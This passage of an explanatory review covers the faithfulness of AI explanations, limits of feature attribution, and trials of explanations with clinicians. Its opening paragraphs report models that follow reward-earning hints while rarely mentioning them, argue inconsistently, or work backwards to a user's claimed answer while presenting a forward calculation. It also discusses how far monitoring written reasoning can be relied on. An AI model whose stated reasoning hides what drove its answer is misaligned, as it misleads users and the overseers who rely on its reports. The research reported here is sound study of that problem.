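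The researchers also trained models on tasks where the hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning models still seem to disclose what influenced their answers more often than earlier models do. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's figure is different because its study used different cues, so neither percentage is a general rate of disclosure.

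The problem also occurs without artificial hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

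All these tests infer that a reason was false without looking inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine. Its written calculation started with a cosine of about 0.8 and arrived at 4, but the circuit showed that it had found 0.8 by working backwards from their answer.

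A chain of thought can leave something out and still be informative. If a hint simply gives the answer, the model can use it without mentioning it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough for the model to have to work through it in writing, a reader could nearly always tell that the model had used it. This offers some reassurance to people who monitor models on hard tasks, but less to someone refused a loan, because a model could refuse her for a simple bad reason without writing it down.

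In 2026, researchers generally treat a chain of thought as useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, but not a reliable record. Atakishiyev and colleagues consider it unclear whether models' answers follow from their stated reasoning.

### A mathematical limit on attribution

Experiments can show that a method failed on certain networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) proved a more general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

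Suppose two lenders score applicants by income alone, in tens of thousands of dollars, and the baseline is an income of 0:

| Income | Score from lender A | Score from lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 (the applicant) | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |

The contribution of income must be 8 − 0 = 8 for both lenders, because the method is complete. But a raise to $50,000 would improve the applicant's score with lender A and lower it with lender B. She can't tell from the 8 which lender she is dealing with. Adding a separate function for missed payments wouldn't help, because linearity keeps the contribution of income at 8.

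Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is general. Any rule for deciding from the contributions whether a raise would help has one success rate on the least favourable model where a raise helps, and another on the least favourable model where a raise hurts. The two rates can't add up to more than 100%, which is the total expected from tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones whose output can bend freely between her value and those outside values, like lender B's. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and the methods usually give the right answer for them. The proof doesn't rule out that the methods could work for someone who knows more about the model, for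 instance that its score never falls as income rises.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about networks trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets, including tables and images, and found that they can be unreliable there too. Plain gradients were often more reliable, at least for small changes, because they depend only on how the model behaves near the applicant, not on a distant baseline.

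People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows are unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took contributions near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. But a contribution can be zero because the output happens to be the same at the baseline, even if a small change to the input would alter the output considerably.

They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, the applicant could ask each lender to score her again with an income of $50,000. This counterfactual answers only that question, but the answer is correct.

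### When methods and measures disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that different methods often give different explanations of the same output, and that practitioners often relied on ad hoc rules to choose between them.

Researchers still sometimes judge an explanation's faithfulness by its plausibility. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) applied three methods to one sentiment classifier. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while an attention-based method often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens. SHAP's results varied from run to run. Kancharla recommends integrated gradients, partly for their faithfulness, but assessed faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the output. If the classifier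 did rely on punctuation, this standard would favour the wrong method.

The measures used to judge explanations also give conflicting results, though a better measure might settle such disputes. Stefanowski points out that too few datasets have known correct explanations to check against. He cites experiments by Guidotti in which explanation methods that closely imitated a model's outputs still missed inputs that mattered.

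Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "The acting is superb and the plot is never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights "never" and another highlights "superb":

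| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability of the word alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "superb" | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Without "never", the sentence would mean that the plot is dull, so "never" scores higher than "superb" on comprehensiveness. But "never" alone conveys no opinion of a film, so "superb" scores higher on sufficiency. The two metrics measure different things, so neither result is a measurement error.

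Shanklin and colleagues show that each of these measures can also conflict with a third, called infidelity. It checks whether the contributions predict how the output changes when someone alters the input:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Suppose an explanation gives "never" a contribution of 0.45 and "superb" 0.15, and deleting either word alone lowers the probability by exactly that amount. If deleting both lowers it by 0.80, the squared error is 0.04, because the contributions add up to only 0.60. Whether the explanation looks perfect therefore depends on which deletions the tester tries.

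Shanklin and colleagues compare eight such measures and conclude that all of them test whether an explanation is accurate but differ over what the explanation means. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the classifier needed the word to produce its output or that the word alone was enough. The researchers argue that the purpose of the explanation should decide which meaning to test. A developer who wants to stop a classifier from relying on a hospital tag needs to know whether the output depends on the tag, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant measure.

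The choice has legal consequences for American lenders, who must give the true principal reasons for refusing credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing those reasons, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among the factors, then lists the factors with the largest shares.

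Suppose an applicant scores 8 points below the reference profile and needs 2 more points to qualify for a loan. Giving her the reference profile's income and job history together would add 6 points, but either alone would add nothing. Giving her its clean payment record would always add 2. The method divides the 6 points equally, so the shares are 3 for income, 3 for job history and 2 for missed payments. A notice with room for two reasons would list income and job history, though changing only one of them wouldn't help her. It would omit her missed payments, even though a clean payment record alone would have qualified her.

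Shanklin and colleagues note that these notices are meant both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications. Listing missed payments better serves the second purpose. An investigator looking for discrimination may care more about which factors account for most of the gap.

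## Whether explanations help people decide better

A faithful explanation can still fail to help its reader. For example, a heatmap may correctly show that a classifier relied on the corner of an X-ray, but a busy doctor may still follow the classifier's wrong diagnosis. Researchers have to observe people making decisions to find out whether explanations improve those decisions.

### Three levels of evaluation

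Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, the system's intended users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without an explanation while researchers count the errors the doctors catch. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to know how much explanations from other people would help with the same task.

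Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with participants who have no special training. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change to get a different output. Researchers may also show participants two explanations and ask which is better.

In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers test explanations without involving people. They measure a stand-in for quality, such as the length of a rule list or an explanation's score on a deletion test. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best after experiments with people have validated that kind of model or explanation. Shortening a rule list from ten rules to seven is an improvement only if people can use the shorter list better.

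Researchers rarely test explanations at the first level. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning examples that looked convincing. Only 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about one paper in twenty overall. Quantitative tests became slightly more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that text researchers also rarely run application-grounded tests, because they take a long time and each applies to only one use.

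There are now more studies in which clinicians evaluate explanations of medical images. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51, including 23 from 2025. But the median study had only 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated just eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

### What a trial has to separate

If doctors who see a classifier's diagnosis and a heatmap do better than doctors who work alone, the diagnosis might account for the whole improvement. To measure what the heatmap adds, researchers need a third group that sees the diagnosis without the heatmap.

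They also need to report separate results for right and wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still raise average accuracy, as in this invented trial with 100 X-rays, of which the classifier gets 80 right:

| Correct diagnoses by doctors | When the classifier is right (80 X-rays) | When it is wrong (20 X-rays) | Total |
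|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Classifier's diagnosis | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 74 | 4 | 78 |

The explanation adds two correct diagnoses overall, but only because doctors now follow the classifier more often whether or not it is right. They gain 7.5 percentage points when it is right and lose 20 when it is wrong. If the classifier is right in a share p of cases, then

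effect of the explanation = 7.5 × p − 20 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 8/11, or about 73%. At a hospital where the classifier is right half the time, doctors who respond in the same way would get about 56% of diagnoses right with the explanation, 62.5% with the classifier's diagnosis alone and 66% with no AI. A better explanation would help doctors accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice.

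Researchers can also test whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) kept an AI's recommended insulin doses but randomly recombined the factors and contributions in the explanations, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians respond to a scrambled explanation as they do to a real one, its content isn't influencing their decisions.

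### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from bad AI advice. According to The Hospitalist, the trial spanned 13 US states and randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

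Each clinician read nine vignettes, which were short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two vignettes came without AI, to establish each clinician's baseline, according to HealthDay (2023). Six others came with AI predictions, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Some of these predictions came from a standard model and the rest from deliberately biased models.

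These are the changes in diagnostic accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did much more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations made no significant difference to that harm. The explanations even exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A radiologist or an engineer might have recognised this as a warning, but most hospital clinicians are neither. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a heatmap beside each X-ray to act as a safety check.

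### Reasons from a language model

Language models can give doctors reasons in words, which may be easier to assess than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

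| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

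The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. This difference is the best estimate of what the reasoning added, but it is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

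Part of that advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But it was no longer significant at the 5% level when they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. It also lost significance when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, though this left out many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference.

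Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, since radiologists who saw the list followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw the reasoning. But radiologists who saw only the diagnosis followed wrong ones about as often as those who also saw the reasoning, so that comparison doesn't support the claim.

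The reasoning does seem to have helped persuade radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, 94% of those who saw its full reasoning followed it, compared with 81% of those who saw the standard output. They reached the right answer, but not by checking the reasoning. Because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, anything that made them agree with it more often would have tended to raise their scores.

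*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) gives less reason for optimism. Physicians made a diagnosis, could revise it after seeing a language model's answer, and could revise it again after seeing the model's chain of thought. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and the chain of thought did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely uncertain, with confidence intervals that run from odds ratios of about 6 to several thousand, so it remains possible that the chain of thought helped somewhat.

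People don't necessarily make better decisions when they can ask a model to explain its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes with their usual resources, and half could also use a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it gained little from its ability.

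### Heatmaps and confidence

Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies of medical images reported a benefit from explanations, using only studies that measured the outcome directly:

| Outcome | Studies | Clearly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

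The seemingly encouraging count for decisions mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of advice. For example, one positive result the review cites is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The prediction produced nearly all the improvement, and the further gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

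Other studies in the review also found that heatmaps add little. Heatmaps did not make 16 orthopaedists more accurate than the AI's predictions alone did. Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as explanations became more detailed. In another experiment the review discusses, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI, with or without numerical details. The review left this experiment out of its main count because people had designed the explanations by hand.

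Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations closer to a dermatologist's reasoning. Their system named recognised signs of melanoma and marked where each appeared on the skin. In a study of 116 clinicians, these explanations increased confidence and trust compared with the same AI without explanations, but did not significantly improve diagnoses.

In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, and others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with marked areas and 85.3% with earlier cases. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the area made correct advice more effective but did not help physicians reject wrong advice.

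### Reviews, facts and flat prices

The same thing happens outside medicine. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

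Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied people who checked factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Both groups reached similar accuracy. Those who read explanations worked faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, though they still did no better overall than people who read the retrieved passages.

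A readable model doesn't by itself help people decide better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a linear model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the price. People who saw the workings of a model with two inputs were better at predicting its outputs, so they understood it by the standard of forward simulation, but they did not make better use of its advice. On unusual flats where the model was badly wrong, seeing the calculation made people less able to notice and correct the mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

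This result matters for Rudin's proposal. A readable model can still help experts find faults such as the asthma rule before anyone uses the model, but an official who is shown how it works alongside each case may not notice when it makes a mistake.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, and whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference. The relative accuracy of the person and the AI mattered more. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Ud Din and colleagues judged the medical imaging studies too different from one another for a meta-analysis, so there is no comparable average for explanations of medical images.

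### Why some explanations help more than others

Expertise protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. These are the shares they rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
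| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, but still followed many of them. The experiment did not test explanations, so it can't show whether experts use them better than beginners do. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was broadly similar for more and less experienced radiologists.

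The effort needed to check an answer accounts for more of the pattern. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI's suggestion of which exit to take. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and checking the suggestion with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. On easy mazes, people could check the answer without help.

Most explanations of medical image classifications don't make the answer easier to check. If a heatmap marks the lower left lung, the doctor knows where the classifier looked, but she still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patient has pneumonia. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review from September 2026, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A fluent explanation may increase this deference if it gives the impression that the answer has already been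 checked.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* gives an example of an explanation that is easy to check. A clinic fast-tracks patients with chest pain who score at least 2 on a short list of factors. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5, and a positive blood test for heart damage adds a point, so the patient qualifies. Anyone can repeat the sum. If a chatbot makes the recommendation instead and a doctor asks what would change it, the chatbot may answer that it depends on the overall picture, which she can't test. Being able to check the clinic's sum doesn't show that its scoring rule is medically sound, though. The people who estimated flat prices faced the same difficulty.

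Ud Din and colleagues argue that the type of explanation matters too, and that examples and clinical concepts work better than heatmaps. In one study, showing 16 readers similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In three small studies of prostate scans, radiologists found heatmaps unhelpful but responded well to interactive explanations that used clinical concepts.

Whether explanations help people decide better is not settled. In the review's own evidence, six clinicians who saw prototypes and concept scores became more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

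The twin-system studies also suggest that explanations may not improve decisions, since seeing similar cases made a network's errors seem less wrong to people. The melanoma explanations used clinical concepts but did not significantly improve diagnoses.

Showing people evidence against the AI's answer may matter more than the format of the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 10 clinicians in which accuracy improved with a "judicial" design that presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Si and colleagues also reduced over-reliance by giving both sides. But listing alternatives is not enough. Radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses from GPT-4 followed wrong first choices more often than any other group. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

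### From vignettes to practice

Most of these results come from vignettes or archived images, which let researchers give everyone the same cases, know the right answers and control how often the AI is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a system that failed so often. If errors are rarer in practice, over-reliance will do less total harm, but doctors may also become less watchful.

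Doctors in a vignette study can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might reveal a mistake, but they also aren't rushed by a full waiting room. The size of an effect in a vignette study is therefore a poor guide to its size in a hospital, where it could be larger or smaller.

Some study designs can also make it harder to tell how much a model helps. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, first alone and then with a language model. They couldn't consult textbooks or guidelines between the rounds. Any improvement might come partly from seeing the cases a second time, and the model might seem more useful than it would to a doctor with her usual references.

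Evidence from real clinics is scarce and mixed. Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested explanations in clinical use or something close to it. In one, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays but did not change their diagnoses, despite the model's high accuracy. Another reported significantly better diagnoses across three centres. The reviewers found almost no evidence on how explanations affect patients' health. They also found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to distrust the AI or stopped reading its explanations.

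A hospital that already uses a classifier could test its explanations by showing them to doctors for only some patients, chosen at random, while still showing the predictions for every patient. Comparing the doctors' decisions with later confirmed diagnoses would show whether the explanations make those decisions more accurate, including when the classifier is wrong.
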